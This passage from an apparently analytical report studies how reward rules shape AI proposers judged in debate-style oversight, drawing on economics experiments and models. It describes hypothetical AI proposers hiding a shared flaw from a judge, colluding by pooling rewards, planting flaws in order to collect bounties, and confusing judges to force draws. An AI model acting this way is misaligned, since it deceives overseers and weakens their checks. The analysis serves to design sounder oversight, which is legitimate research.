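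The payoffs explain much of the difference. Hiding pays twice as much as revealing, but only if every seller hides, so it is the better choice when the chance that all rivals will hide is above 50%. With one rival, that rival must be more than 50% likely to hide; with three who choose independently, each must be more than 79% likely. Sellers in pairs hid the charge 73% of the time, which would be too low to make hiding worthwhile in a group of four.

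This result may not apply to a product that informed buyers would refuse. A seller in the experiment could always get the extra 5 by revealing the charge. If revealing it had paid nothing, hiding it would never have been the worse choice, and adding sellers wouldn't have given anyone a reason to reveal it. The evidence on groups of four with fixed rivals is also limited to five groups.

The power to reveal the charge also raised prices. Pairs who stayed together sold at an average price of 4.36 when they could also hide or reveal the charge, compared with 1.46 when they could only set prices. Normann and Wenzel attribute the higher prices to the threat of revealing the charge if a rival cut its price. Other pairs, who could only choose whether to hide or reveal the charge, hid it every time. AI proposers that meet repeatedly might likewise threaten to expose a shared flaw to stop each other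 from competing too hard.

More sellers don't always make a market more transparent. Normann and Wenzel mention an experiment by Kalayci in which the number of sellers had no effect on how complicated they made their products. Many hidden costs also persisted in the larger markets studied in *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, a discussion paper by Fehr and Wu (2025). Each of these markets had six human sellers and ten human buyers, and buyers could choose not to buy. Sellers could add up to six extra features to a basic phone, each with its own value and price. Buyers saw the basic price at once but had to click through the features one at a time, and paid a small amount for every second they spent looking.

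When the extra features could add value, buyers received only 11% of the available gains at first and about two-thirds by the later rounds. In markets where buyers could see each phone's overall value, they received 97%. Buyers examined at most one phone in about 40% of cases. Sellers put the worst features at the end of the list, where buyers were least likely to see them.

When the features added only complexity, sellers in three of the six markets kept their phones complicated and took a similar share of the gains. In the other three, buyers avoided complicated phones, and sellers gradually simplified them until buyers received nearly all the gains. Buyers can therefore put pressure on sellers by choosing simpler products, even if nobody exposes a defect, but only if they can see which products are complicated. The hospital's judge may see two clear, simple plans, neither of which mentions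 the backup.

Sellers in this experiment could complicate or simplify only their own phones and could not tell buyers what was wrong with everyone's. Fehr and Wu therefore measure how well buyers find hidden costs for themselves rather than whether rivals reveal them. Neither experiment varied what buyers would get by walking away, so the finding that a better outside option makes it easier for sellers to stay silent still rests on theory.

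### How far AI proposers resemble sellers

A proposer rewarded for being chosen has much the same reason to stay silent as a seller with a hidden charge. One warning about the backup would inform the judge about both plans, just as one firm's announcement informs buyers about the whole market. A judge that doesn't know about the flaw is like an unaware buyer, so its right to reject every plan doesn't reduce the proposers' expected rewards while they stay silent.

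The most important difference is that proposers don't set prices. An honest seller has to cut its profit to win customers, and a better outside option forces it to cut more. A winning proposer gets the same reward however good the judge's alternative is. Suppose plan B's proposer reveals the untested backup and adds a test and a repair to its own plan, and plan A's proposer has no chance to respond. If the repaired plan is better than both plan A and the old system, plan B's proposer wins the full reward, whereas it would have had a 30% chance of winning if it had said nothing. A better status quo removes this incentive only if it is better than the repaired plan. For flaws that a proposer can repair, the market models therefore probably make silence look more attractive than it would be for AI systems. If the flaw can't be repaired, the proposer is in the same position as a firm whose product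 informed buyers would refuse.

Sellers also know about their hidden charges because they set them, but AI proposers may have overlooked the backup. In that case, adding more proposers would help only if one of them noticed the problem.

Even when all the proposers know about the defect, adding more of them may do less than adding sellers did in Düsseldorf. The 79% figure holds only if rivals choose independently, and copies of one model may all make the same choice. If three rival copies always choose alike, hiding is the better choice once they are more than 50% likely to hide, as with a single rival.

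Unlike a shopper who walks away, the hospital can also decide what the proposers receive when it rejects both plans. It can give an extra reward to the one that told it about the backup.

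## Which rewards and roles would make exposing a shared flaw pay?

In the exposure game, a proposer gains from exposing a shared flaw only if a rejection is worth more to it than its chance of winning. The hospital can change that comparison by paying for the information, getting it from someone who has no plan to protect, giving proposers another chance after a rejection, or penalizing silence. The calculations below on bounties, critics, second rounds and test costs extend the exposure game and don't come from the literature.

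### A bounty for reporting the flaw

Suppose the judge pays a bounty, *b*, to a proposer that reports a flaw, but only if the judge upholds the report and rejects both plans. If *b* is a share of the prize for winning, the gain from exposing the flaw becomes *k*(*r* + *b* − *p*), so the proposer reports the flaw if *b* is more than *p* − *r*. Concern for the hospital changed the formula in the same way, but the judge can't control how much a proposer cares.

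If proposers get nothing else from a rejection, plan A's proposer, which has a 70% chance of winning, gains from exposing a shared flaw only if the bounty is more than 0.7 of the prize. The threshold is 0.3 for plan B's proposer and 0.2 for one of five equal rivals. The bounty only has to be large enough for the proposer least likely to win among those that know about the flaw.

Each proposer's choice depends on its own estimate of its chance of winning. If plan B's proposer is as overconfident as the models in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, a bounty of 0.4 might be too small to get it to expose the flaw, even though plan B is actually behind.

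A proposer's choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose two proposers are equally matched, the bounty is 0.3, and the judge rejects both plans 80% of the time after a report. If the rival stays silent, reporting the flaw is worth 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34, which is less than the 0.5 from staying silent too. If the rival reports it, staying silent is worth only 0.1, while also reporting it for half the bounty is worth 0.22. Both staying silent and both reporting are therefore stable outcomes. The judge could try to encourage disclosure by questioning the proposers separately, so that neither can count on the other's silence.

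A bounty for exposing a shared flaw wouldn't work on proposers that pool their rewards, as copies of one model might. Two such proposers are certain to win the prize between them, so the bounty would have to exceed the whole prize. They would then earn more from a flaw than from a win, and could put one in both plans in order to report it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 study of how well judges cope with more capable debaters, assumes that the debaters oppose each other and warns that advanced agents might instead collaborate to deceive the judge.

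Bounties also encourage false reports. If the judge believes an invented flaw 30% of the time, a bounty of 0.8 gives plan B's proposer an expected gain of 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.15 from inventing one. A penalty of 0.25 for each report the judge rejects turns this into a loss of 0.025. If the judge upholds 80% of true reports, reporting a real flaw under the same penalty still gains plan B's proposer 0.35 and plan A's proposer 0.03, so both would report the untested backup and neither would invent a flaw. The hospital can test for some flaws directly instead of relying on the judge's opinion. For example, it can try to restore the backup and pay the bounty only if the restore fails.

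### A critic with no plan to protect

A critic has no chance of winning the contract, so *p* is 0 and any bounty makes it worthwhile to report a flaw it already knows about. Getting it to look for flaws takes a larger bounty. If reviewing the plans costs the critic 0.05 of the prize and has a 10% chance of producing a report that the judge upholds, the bounty has to be more than 0.5 of the prize.

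Without a penalty, the critic should report everything it can think of. With a bounty of *b* and a penalty of *f* for a failed report, it gains from speaking only when its confidence that the judge will uphold the report is above

$$\frac{f}{b+f}.$$

With a bounty of 1 and a penalty of 3, the critic reports a flaw when it is more than 75% confident. Cutting the penalty to 1 lowers the threshold to 50%, which produces more warnings and more false alarms.

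A critic can be sure that a flaw is real and still doubt that the judge will agree. Suppose the judge upholds 80% of reports of real flaws and 30% of reports of imaginary ones. If the critic earns a bounty of 1 for each upheld report and pays a penalty for each rejected one, it can profit from inventing flaws when the penalty is below about 0.43. When the penalty is above 4, it should expect to lose by reporting even a flaw it is certain about. At a penalty of 3, it has to be more than 90% sure that the flaw is real to expect a gain from reporting. The range between these limits is narrower with a less accurate judge. If the judge upheld 60% of reports of real flaws and 50% of reports of imaginary ones, the penalty would have to be between 1 and 1.5.

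So a critic is only as useful as the judge's ability to check what it reports. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that debate improved on a single one-sided adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. The pairs above that level included Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash. Panels of AI judges can be unreliable too. Prasad and Nguyen tried one on their 60 debates, found that only 38.3% of its decisions were unanimous, and didn't use it for their main findings. Those debates were about policy, though, and judges should agree more easily on whether a backup restores.

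The hospital also has to choose what kind of critic to use. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different belief about the facts. In the model, the further apart their beliefs are, the harder the adviser works to find evidence and the less of it the adviser reveals. A critic that already doubts the backup would put more effort into testing it than a neutral one, but might not report a successful restore. The hospital can limit such omissions by requiring the critic to register each test before running it and to publish the result.

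### A second round

Resubmission makes a rejection valuable to proposers without a separate payment. Let *V* be a proposer's chance of winning the next round and *d* the discount for delay, so that a win in the next round is worth *d* times a win now. Then *r* is *dV*, and exposing the flaw pays if *dV* is more than *p*. With *d* at 0.9:

| Proposer | Chance now (*p*) | Chance next round (*V*) | Value of next round (*dV*) | Gains from exposure? |
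|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rival that alone can repair the flaw | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Equal rival when both can repair it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | No |
| Favourite that alone can repair it | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | Yes, barely |
| Weaker proposer that would catch up in a new round | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Yes |

Resubmission therefore encourages a proposer to expose a flaw when it can repair the flaw and its rival can't. A test restore is easy to copy, so once plan B's proposer has mentioned it, plan A's proposer can add the same test. The contest is then back where it began, except that the decision has been delayed.

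The hospital could protect the proposer that exposed the flaw by letting only that proposer resubmit. The next round would then be worth 0.9 to plan B's proposer, far more than its present 0.3. But the hospital would lose plan A, which is worth 2 more than plan B once both have a working backup. The hospital would lose less by paying a modest bounty, if it can afford one.

Two proposers can't both gain from a second round, because their chances of winning add up to at most 1 in either round and the delay shrinks the second prize. Resubmission therefore doesn't give both a reason to want rejection, as a fixed *r* above 0.5 would. One rival will normally want to defend the plans against a false claim that they share a flaw.

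The other rival, the weaker proposer in the last row of the table, may still want to raise a flaw because a new round lets it study the winning plan and improve its own. It would gain just as much if the flaw were imaginary. Limiting the second round to repairs of the flaw that the judge upheld would remove most of this advantage.

A second round helps little with flaws that nobody can repair. If the hospital's backup opens only with software from a company that has closed, new plans will have the same flaw, and *V* may be close to 0. The hospital would need a bounty or a critic to learn about the flaw.

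### An advocate for keeping the old system

Someone could also have the job of arguing against both plans. In *Advocates*, the main economic model of assigned sides, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask why courts and governments use people who each defend one interest instead of one neutral investigator who could look at everything. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the model in *Sequential Advocacy* and extend it over time.

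Suppose the hospital can raise its IT budget, cut it or leave it alone. There may be a good reason to raise it and, independently, a good reason to cut it. The hospital raises the budget if it has evidence only for raising it, and cuts the budget if it has evidence only for cutting it. It keeps the status quo if it has evidence for both, because the two reasons cancel out, or if it has evidence for neither.

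The hospital can't write a contract that pays for good evidence, because a court couldn't verify its quality. It can pay according to the decision, but that makes a single investigator hard to motivate. If the hospital rewards her for a change in the budget, she stops looking once she finds a reason to raise it, since also finding a reason to cut it would bring the decision back to the status quo. If it rewards her for the status quo, she can collect the reward without looking at all.

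With two advocates, each earns a reward only when the decision goes their way. Let *K* be the cost of a search and *x* the chance that it produces evidence. An advocate wins when they find something and the other doesn't, so the reward that just covers the cost is

$$\frac{K}{x(1-x)}.$$

If a search costs 1 and succeeds 25% of the time, the reward is 5.33. Each advocate wins it 18.75% of the time and so earns 1 on average, exactly the cost of the search. The hospital gets both searches and doesn't overpay, even though nobody earns anything from the status quo.

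That changes when evidence can arrive partway through. If the advocate for a bigger budget finds a good reason early on, the other advocate can no longer win and can at best restore the status quo. Beniers and colleagues show that this advocate stops searching unless it is also rewarded when the status quo is kept. That reward gives it a reason to keep searching, much as counting a rejection as a draw gave the weaker proposer in the exposure game a reason to report a flaw it knew about.

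The payment is expensive because an advocate can now earn something for doing nothing. Suppose each reason has a 50% chance of existing, and a search has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. An advocate whose first search fails has only a one in six chance of succeeding with a second. To keep both advocates searching, the hospital has to pay 6 for the status quo and 12 for a win. On average, each advocate then earns 4.25 more than searching costs, compared with 0.5 more if all the evidence came out at the end.

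If each side searches only once, having them search in turn removes this surplus. The second advocate's contract can depend on what the first one found, so the hospital rewards the status quo only when the second advocate has to find something to produce that outcome. Beniers and colleagues compare this to government budgets, where spending ministries make their case first and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Searching in turn takes longer or collects less information.

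They also mention a solution with a third agent. Two advocates search first, with no reward for the status quo. If one of them finds evidence, the decision-maker hires someone new and rewards them for returning the decision to the status quo. In the hospital example, the judge would provisionally choose plan A and then bring in an advocate for the old system, who would earn a reward only if the judge changed course. With a 25% chance of finding a fatal flaw and a search cost of 1, a reward of 4 is enough. The hospital would also avoid examining plan B unless plan A failed.

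The model fits the hospital's choice between two plans only loosely. Good evidence for both plan A and plan B is not a reason to keep the old system. The agents in the model also can't forge or conceal evidence, so it can be used to work out how to make them search but not how to make them honest. An advocate rewarded whenever the hospital keeps the old system would attack a sound plan as readily as a flawed one, and would keep quiet about the old system's crashes.

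Exposing the untested backup also doesn't help this advocate's case if the old system relies on the backup just as much. A critic who earns a bounty for each upheld flaw would still report it. *Partisan Advocates*, a paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends Dewatripont and Tirole's approach to contracts that depend on the information an agent provides as well as on the decision. It finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when they work as advocates. For a shared flaw, this supports using a critic that wants to find problems, but rewarding it for the problems it finds, whatever the judge decides.

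### Making proposers prove their case

The hospital can also avoid paying for bad news by treating silence as a bad sign. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a sceptical decision-maker understands why interested parties withhold facts and assumes the worst about anything they could have shown but didn't.

Suppose proposers can prove what share of the records the backup restores. A proposer that can prove 100% will do so. The judge then knows that a silent proposer has a lower figure, so a proposer with 99% is better off showing it than letting the judge assume something worse. The same reasoning applies to each lower figure, until only a proposer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by showing it. A judge who knows which facts matter and what the proposers want can learn all of those facts this way, even from a single proposer.

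Under a forced choice, however, the judge can't use this scepticism to penalise proposers that stay silent about a shared flaw. The judge assumes that the backup is useless, subtracts 12 from both plans, and picks plan A at −2 over plan B at −4. If the judge can reject both plans, it keeps the old system at those values, so a proposer that stays silent can no longer win.

This rule changes the payoffs in the exposure game. If a test costs 0.05 of the prize and the backup has a 60% chance of working, running the test is worth 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to plan B's proposer, well above the cost. The proposer shows the result if the restore works and may hide it if the restore fails, but in that case the judge rejects both plans anyway. If the judge asks for the evidence, the rule also gives a proposer that had never thought about the backup a reason to check it.

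One successful test clears both plans, so each proposer may wait for the other to run it. The hospital can prevent this by accepting a proposer's evidence only for that proposer's own plan. Both proposers would then run the same test, which wastes some effort but also makes a faked result easier to spot.

The bigger problem is that judges will reject sound plans for lack of proof. Suppose a plan rests on 20 assumptions, all true, and the proposer has a 95% chance of being able to document each one. The chance of documenting all 20 is only 36%, so a judge who assumes the worst about every gap would reject nearly two-thirds of such plans. It makes more sense to demand proof where a failure would be disastrous and testing is easy, as with the backup.

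The judge also has to know what to ask for. One way to avoid this problem is to make each proposer list everything its plan relies on, with evidence for each item, and to offer a critic a bounty for finding anything important missing from the list. This would combine scepticism with competition, and Milgrom and Roberts find that in some settings the two are enough together but not separately.

Kenton and colleagues put a burden of proof into their debate experiments. They told the judge to mark a maths solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced outside result without proving it, because the solver might cite results that don't exist. Standard facts from an undergraduate degree needed no proof. The judge had to decide which results counted as standard, and the hospital would likewise have to decide whether a working backup counts as a standard fact.

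### When both debaters are wrong

A debater has an incentive to expose a flaw only when the flaw hurts its opponent more than itself. This limits the usual argument for debate, given in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), that competition encourages models to find and explain subtle flaws that a human or a weaker model lacks the expertise, care or time to notice.

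In Irving and colleagues' original design, one debater wins even if both answers are wrong, and it gets the same reward as for a correct answer.

Their theory deals with this before the argument starts by letting the debaters choose their own answers. If Alice opens with a bad answer, Bob can give a better one and win. In the hospital's case, Bob could answer "keep the old system until someone has restored the backup". A debate with free answers can therefore include the status quo even if the judge has no reject-all option, but only if a debater thinks of that answer at the start. In their holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska, then changes her mind and says Hawaii, and the judge should rule against her because she has in effect conceded. The judge should likewise rule against a debater that notices the backup problem halfway through and changes its answer.

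Experiments that assign the debaters their answers remove this option. Irving and colleagues ran one with pictures of handwritten digits that only the debaters could see. One debater claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network. The debater whose digit the network rated as more likely won, regardless of how it rated the other eight digits. With six pixels revealed, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Ignoring the other digits was harmless because one claim was always correct. If the picture had shown a 5 and the debaters had claimed 8 and 9, the judge would still have had to pick one.

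In another version, the judge could choose any of the ten digits and the liar didn't have to commit to a claim. The honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4%. The liar could now change its story and won whenever the judge chose any wrong digit, so the drop doesn't show that a wider choice of verdicts makes judges worse. It does show why it matters who is rewarded when a verdict matches neither claim, because here the liar won in that case and so gained from confusing the judge.

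*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, relies more heavily on one side being honest. The debates used tricky physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when an iceberg containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a worse one. The judge was to assume that at least one of them never lied or misled, so a debater caught lying should lose and any claim both accepted should count as true.

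The rule makes judging easier, but it is the opposite of the sceptical judge's rule. If both hospital proposers say that the backup works, the judge has to accept it. The rule can mislead the judge even when both proposers are honest, because they may both have failed to check the backup.

Barnes and colleagues argue that how the judge behaves when both debaters lie "doesn't really matter" in theory. If honesty beats every kind of lie, honesty is still the best strategy, and debaters who play well won't both lie. They are less sure about training, where both debaters may start out dishonest. A judge who reliably prefers only perfect honesty gives a debater no reward for lying a little less, so it may never learn to be honest.

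A good rule for that stage is hard to find. If the judge chooses the answer that seems more likely to be true, a lie may go unpunished, since catching plan A's proposer in a lie about its price doesn't make plan B safe. If the first debater caught lying loses, both debaters have a reason to avoid saying anything the judge can check. A reader's comment on the report suggests that the second rule would still push training in the right direction, because the more dishonest of two liars will usually be caught first. The commenter adds that this depends on how much judges reward catching an error that has little to do with the question.

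### What a "neither" verdict would add

A third verdict, "neither", would let the judge reject both answers. As in the exposure game, the weaker debater would have a reason to expose a shared flaw if this verdict counted as a draw, but not if it counted as a loss for both debaters. Alternatively, a third debater could act as a critic, who would win whenever the judge chose "neither", while both proposers would lose.

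Irving and colleagues point out that games with more than two players are harder to solve, and that the most impressive training results at the time came from two-player games. A judge could keep to two players by holding two debates. The first would be between plans A and B, and the second between the winning plan and a critic who argues that the hospital should reject it. This order is similar to the one Beniers and colleagues recommend, and the second debate holds the winning plan to an absolute standard.

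Rewarding a "neither" verdict also gives debaters a reason to confuse the judge. Barnes and colleagues worry that a dishonest debater could force a draw with an argument too long or too complicated for either side to follow. In one of their physics debates, the person playing both sides was fairly sure that an argument from the Bernoulli principle was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. If a draw caused by confusion counted as half a win, a losing debater would make more confusing arguments. The judge should therefore reject both plans only for a specific flaw, such as "nobody has restored this backup", not because the debate was hard to follow.

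Calibration is also a problem. Irving and colleagues note that we could see if debaters admitted ignorance too often, but might not notice when they should have admitted it and didn't. The same applies to a "neither" verdict. The hospital would notice if a judge rejected every plan, but it wouldn't see the shared flaws the judge had missed until something went wrong.

Training would also lose information if both debaters got the same reward whenever the judge rejected their answers, because the reward wouldn't reflect which answer was less dishonest. A judge could avoid this by still ranking the rejected answers and giving the better one a slightly higher reward.

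No published debate or critic-training experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test a "neither" verdict on two competing answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges working alone or in groups of three to seven must decide which side is right. In the closest designs, judges assess one answer at a time. In one set of instructions from Kenton and colleagues, Alice wins if her answer is correct and Bob wins if it isn't, even though Bob never speaks. The judge can therefore reject Alice's answer, but there is no second answer that could share its flaw.

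Results from Kenton and colleagues suggest that the critic's role matters in training. When they trained a single model directly on an AI judge's scores, the scores kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. The failure was easy to measure because the experiment used maths questions with known answers, but it would be harder to measure with hospital plans.

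A direct test could give judges pairs of plans in which both are sound, one is flawed, or both share a flaw, and let them choose either plan or "neither". Researchers could vary the reward for a "neither" verdict and count how often the proposers report real flaws and how often they invent them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* has a useful method for assessing the judges. It counts how often debate changes a wrong belief to a right one and how often it does the reverse.

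Such a test would have to train the proposers under each rule, since an incentive that is good in theory may not produce the behaviour it rewards. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents in a version of debate where one agent defends claims and another estimates how likely they are to be true. The agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information, instead of behaving as the theory predicts. A bounty of 0.8 might fail in the same way if the proposers seldom try reporting a flaw during training and so never learn that doing so earns a higher reward.

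## How does the option change the plans and the advice a judge receives?

A judge's right to reject every plan can improve the plans even if no proposer mentions a flaw. Suppose both of the hospital's proposers know that the backup can't be restored, and either could include a working one in its plan with extra work. A proposer that expects the judge to reject flawed plans may include the working backup and say nothing about its rival. But the right to reject can also distort advice, because an adviser may recommend the plan the judge is most likely to accept instead of the best one.

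### Fixing the flaw quietly

This model, like the exposure game, is only an illustration and doesn't come from the literature. Two equally matched proposers each decide whether to remove a flaw they both know about. If the flaw can't be removed, they choose only whether to expose it. The payoffs are those of the exposure game, with a rejection payoff of 0. The judge spots the flaw unaided with probability *q* and, if the rules allow, avoids a plan they know is flawed.

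Under a forced choice, if both proposers leave the flaw in, each wins half the time. If only one removes it, that proposer wins whenever the judge spots the flaw in the rival's plan and half the time otherwise, a total chance of (1 + *q*)/2. Removing the flaw when the rival has left it in therefore raises a proposer's chance of winning by *q*/2.

Under a reject-all option, two flawed plans both lose if the judge spots the flaw, which happens with probability *q*, so a proposer that leaves the flaw in wins only (1 − *q*)/2 of the time. If it removes the flaw and its rival does not, it wins (1 + *q*)/2 of the time, the same as under a forced choice. Removing the flaw therefore raises its chance of winning by *q*, twice the gain under a forced choice.

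If a proposer with a clean plan can also prove that its rival's plan is flawed, it always wins against that plan. Removing the flaw from its own plan then raises its chance of winning by 1/2 under a forced choice and by (1 + *q*)/2 under a reject-all option. The option adds *q*/2 to the gain, the same amount as without proof.

If the rival has already removed the flaw, the option adds nothing. The judge has a clean plan to choose, so a proposer that leaves the flaw in loses to its rival when the judge spots it, whichever rule applies. With *q* at 0.4, removing the flaw raises a proposer's chance of winning by these amounts:

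| Rival's plan | Forced choice | Reject-all option |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, and nobody can prove it | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Flawed, and a clean proposer can prove it | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Clean, and nobody can prove a flaw | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose a working backup costs a proposer 0.3 of the prize and nobody can prove anything. If the judge must choose a plan, neither proposer builds a backup. If the judge can reject both plans, a proposer gains from building one only if the rival doesn't, so the hospital can end up with one clean plan and one flawed plan. The judge then picks the clean plan 70% of the time. If neither proposer can predict what the other will do, each builds the backup half the time, and both plans are still flawed a quarter of the time.

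The option helps only when the judge has some chance, *q*, of finding the flaw. Being able to prove a rival's flaw adds (1 − *q*)/2 under either rule, which is more than the option adds when *q* is below one half.

The rewards that encourage proposers to expose a flaw can weaken their incentive to fix it. If a proposer's reward for a rejection is *r*, the gain from removing the flaw when the rival hasn't is *q*(1 − *r*). When a rejection counts as a draw, this gain is *q*/2, the same as under a forced choice. Counting a rejection as a draw gives a weaker proposer a reason to report a shared flaw, but it also removes the extra incentive to fix the flaw that the reject option can provide.

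A bounty for reporting flaws has a similar problem. Suppose, with the numbers above, that the rival's plan is flawed and the rival reports nothing. A proposer whose own plan has a flaw expects 0.3 if it leaves the flaw in and says nothing, and 0.4 after costs if it fixes the flaw quietly. If the judge always upholds a true report, a bounty above 0.4 makes it more profitable to leave the flaw in and report it than to fix it. This threshold rises to 0.7 if a proposer with a clean plan can prove its rival's flaw.

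The model also assumes that effort always removes the flaw. When effort only makes success more likely, stricter checks can lead applicants to do less work. *A Model of Challenge Funds* (Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton, 2021) finds this effect in grant competitions. In its model, many applicants have ideas of varying promise and decide how much to invest in them. Suppose the funder can support half the applicants. If it judges proposals by how promising they look, the applicants with the better ideas invest enough to win funding, and 35% of all applicants end up with a funded project that works. If a perfect pilot study first shows which projects work, the figure falls to 15%.

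Part of the reason is that this funder spends its whole budget, even on projects that failed the pilot. Applicants know this, so they have less to gain from success. The same equations give 25% for a funder that refuses failed projects. The right to reject therefore restores some of the lost effort, but the funder would still do better without the pilot. According to Boleslavsky and colleagues, perfect testing is the better choice when the budget covers fewer than about 28% of applicants.

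### A higher bar or another proposer?

A judge who wants better plans could raise the minimum standard for accepting one or invite another proposer. Economists have compared these two approaches in auctions, where the minimum standard is the reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept.

Suppose two bidders each value an item at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the item is worth nothing to the seller. The price rises until one bidder drops out, so the winner pays the lower of the two values, which is 1/3 on average. The best reserve price is 1/2. A quarter of the time both bidders are willing to pay that much, and the price averages 2/3. Half the time only one is, and pays 1/2. The rest of the time the item doesn't sell. The seller's expected revenue is

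$$\tfrac14\times\tfrac23+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac{5}{12}.$$

The reserve price therefore earns the seller an extra 1/12 on average, but it leaves a one in four chance of no sale. Adding a third bidder instead would earn the seller more, since the expected revenue with three bidders and no reserve price is 1/2, and the item would always sell.

Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, show that this holds much more widely. Under standard assumptions, an ordinary auction with one extra bidder earns more than the best possible negotiation without that bidder. They conclude that a seller should usually look for more bidders before designing the ideal selling procedure.

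Brown University's lecture notes *The Bulow-Klemperer Theorem* (2025) give a short proof. The seller could run the best auction for two bidders and, if the item doesn't sell, give it to a third bidder for free. This still earns 5/12, but now someone always gets the item. If the bidders' values are drawn independently from the same suitably regular distribution, an ordinary auction earns the most of any auction that always hands over the item. An ordinary auction with three bidders must therefore earn at least 5/12.

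A reserve price also requires the seller to commit to rejecting low bids, even a bid of 0.4 for an item worth nothing to them. If bidders expect the item to be relisted immediately, they can wait for a lower reserve. AI proposers may be able to resubmit within minutes, so a judge who allows quick second rounds can't count on a high standard for acceptance to produce better first offers.

The auction result suggests that the hospital should invite a third AI system before raising the bar above the value of the old system. But the result depends on every bidder being "serious", which Bulow and Klemperer define as valuing the item at least as much as the seller does. If the third bidder is serious only with probability *s*, the expected revenue without a reserve price is 1/3 + *s*/6. This is more than two bidders with the reserve price would bring in only if *s* is above one half.

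A proposer whose plan relies on the same bad backup may not be serious in this sense, because the hospital would be better off keeping its old system. Suppose plans are worth between 0 and 10 with a working backup, and a bad backup lowers each plan's value by 12. Every plan is then worth at most −2. Inviting more proposers brings the best plan's value closer to −2 but never above it, so a judge who can't reject every plan still makes the hospital worse off.

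Extra proposers reduce the risk that every plan is flawed when their flaws are independent. If each plan had an independent 50% chance of a bad backup, adding a third plan would cut the chance that all of them had one from 25% to 12.5%. If all the plans relied on the same backup, the chance would stay at 50% however many plans there were. Different AI models' mistakes overlap, which suggests that a third AI system will often add less protection than a third independent bidder would.

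### Just enough evidence

The bar also affects how thoroughly proposers test their plans. Suppose a proposer can choose which test to run but must publish the result. The judge thinks the plan has a 30% chance of being sound and will adopt it only if that chance reaches 50%. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after the work of Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow.

The proposer needs evidence only because the judge can reject the plan, and it wants a test that the plan will pass as often as possible. The best test for the proposer passes every sound plan and just enough unsound ones that the judge believes a plan that passes has exactly a 50% chance of being sound. The plan then passes with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60%. For the backup, such a test might restore a few small files but leave out the main database.

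The judge gains nothing from this test compared with rejecting the plan untested. If a sound plan is worth 0.5 more than the old system and an unsound one 0.5 less, a plan that passes is worth the same on average as the old system. A test that always revealed whether a plan was sound would pass only 30% of plans, but would be worth 0.15 to the judge on average.

The proposer would provide more evidence if it believed the judge would hold to a higher bar. If the judge could commit to rejecting any plan with less than a 75% chance of being sound, the proposer would choose a harder test, which plans would pass 40% of the time, and the judge would gain 0.1 on average. But a judge who saw evidence that a plan had a 60% chance of being sound would want to approve it, and a proposer that expected this would choose the easier test.

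Competition for a single slot can replace this commitment. *Limited Capacity in Project Selection* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2015) models a funder considering two proposals, each with a backer who chooses how to test it. If the funder can support both, each backer provides just enough evidence to win support. If it can support only one, a proposal with just enough evidence loses to one with slightly stronger evidence, so both backers run more revealing tests.

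With the same 30% starting chance and 50% bar, their formula gives a large improvement. Each proposer's test has a 57% chance of showing that its plan is unsound. Otherwise, the judge's estimate of the plan's chance of being sound falls between 50% and 88%, with every value equally likely. The judge adopts a plan 68% of the time, and 71% of adopted plans are sound.

The bar is still important when there are two rivals. Setting it to zero in the formula gives a forced choice, where each proposer's evidence leaves the judge with an estimate somewhere between 0 and 60%. The judge's average gain over keeping the old system is then:

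| Situation | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | −0.10 |
| Judge can reject both, but the tests don't change | 0.02 |
| Judge can reject both, and proposers change their tests | 0.14 |
| Both proposers' tests reveal everything | 0.26 |

So more than half of the improvement from −0.10 to 0.14 comes from proposers testing more thoroughly because they expect the judge to reject weak plans. A judge who announced the option to reject only after the tests would lose most of the improvement.

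Boleslavsky and Cotton also find that rivals reveal everything if both plans look good enough from the start. If the judge accepts only plans with at least a 50% chance of being sound, this happens when each plan starts with at least a two-thirds chance. A lone proposer with such a plan would run no informative test, because the judge would accept the plan anyway.

These results assume that the judge learns nothing about one plan from the quality of the other. If the only doubt is whether the shared backup works, one proposer's test changes the judge's opinion of both plans equally. A more revealing test gives the proposer no advantage over its rival and makes the judge more likely to reject both plans. Each proposer therefore provides just enough evidence to avoid rejection, as it would without competition. Competition improves the evidence on how well each plan suits the hospital, but gives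 neither proposer a reason to test the backup properly.

### Recommending what the judge will accept

The most serious drawback of the option is that it can make advice less honest. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who knows how good several projects are and wants the decision-maker to choose the best one. The two disagree only about the outside option, which has some value to the decision-maker and none to the adviser.

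To apply their main example to the hospital, suppose a single AI system has prepared both plans. Its reward equals the value of the plan that goes ahead, or 0 if the judge rejects both. On a new scale, plan A is worth either 1 or 7, depending on whether the commercial product suits the hospital's wards, and plan B is worth either 4 or 6. Each plan's two possible values are equally likely. The AI system knows the actual values but can't prove them.

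An honest AI system recommends plan A only when that plan is worth 7. It recommends plan B whenever plan A is worth 1, so a recommended plan B is worth 5 on average. As long as the old system is worth 5 or less, the judge can accept every recommendation and get an average of 6.

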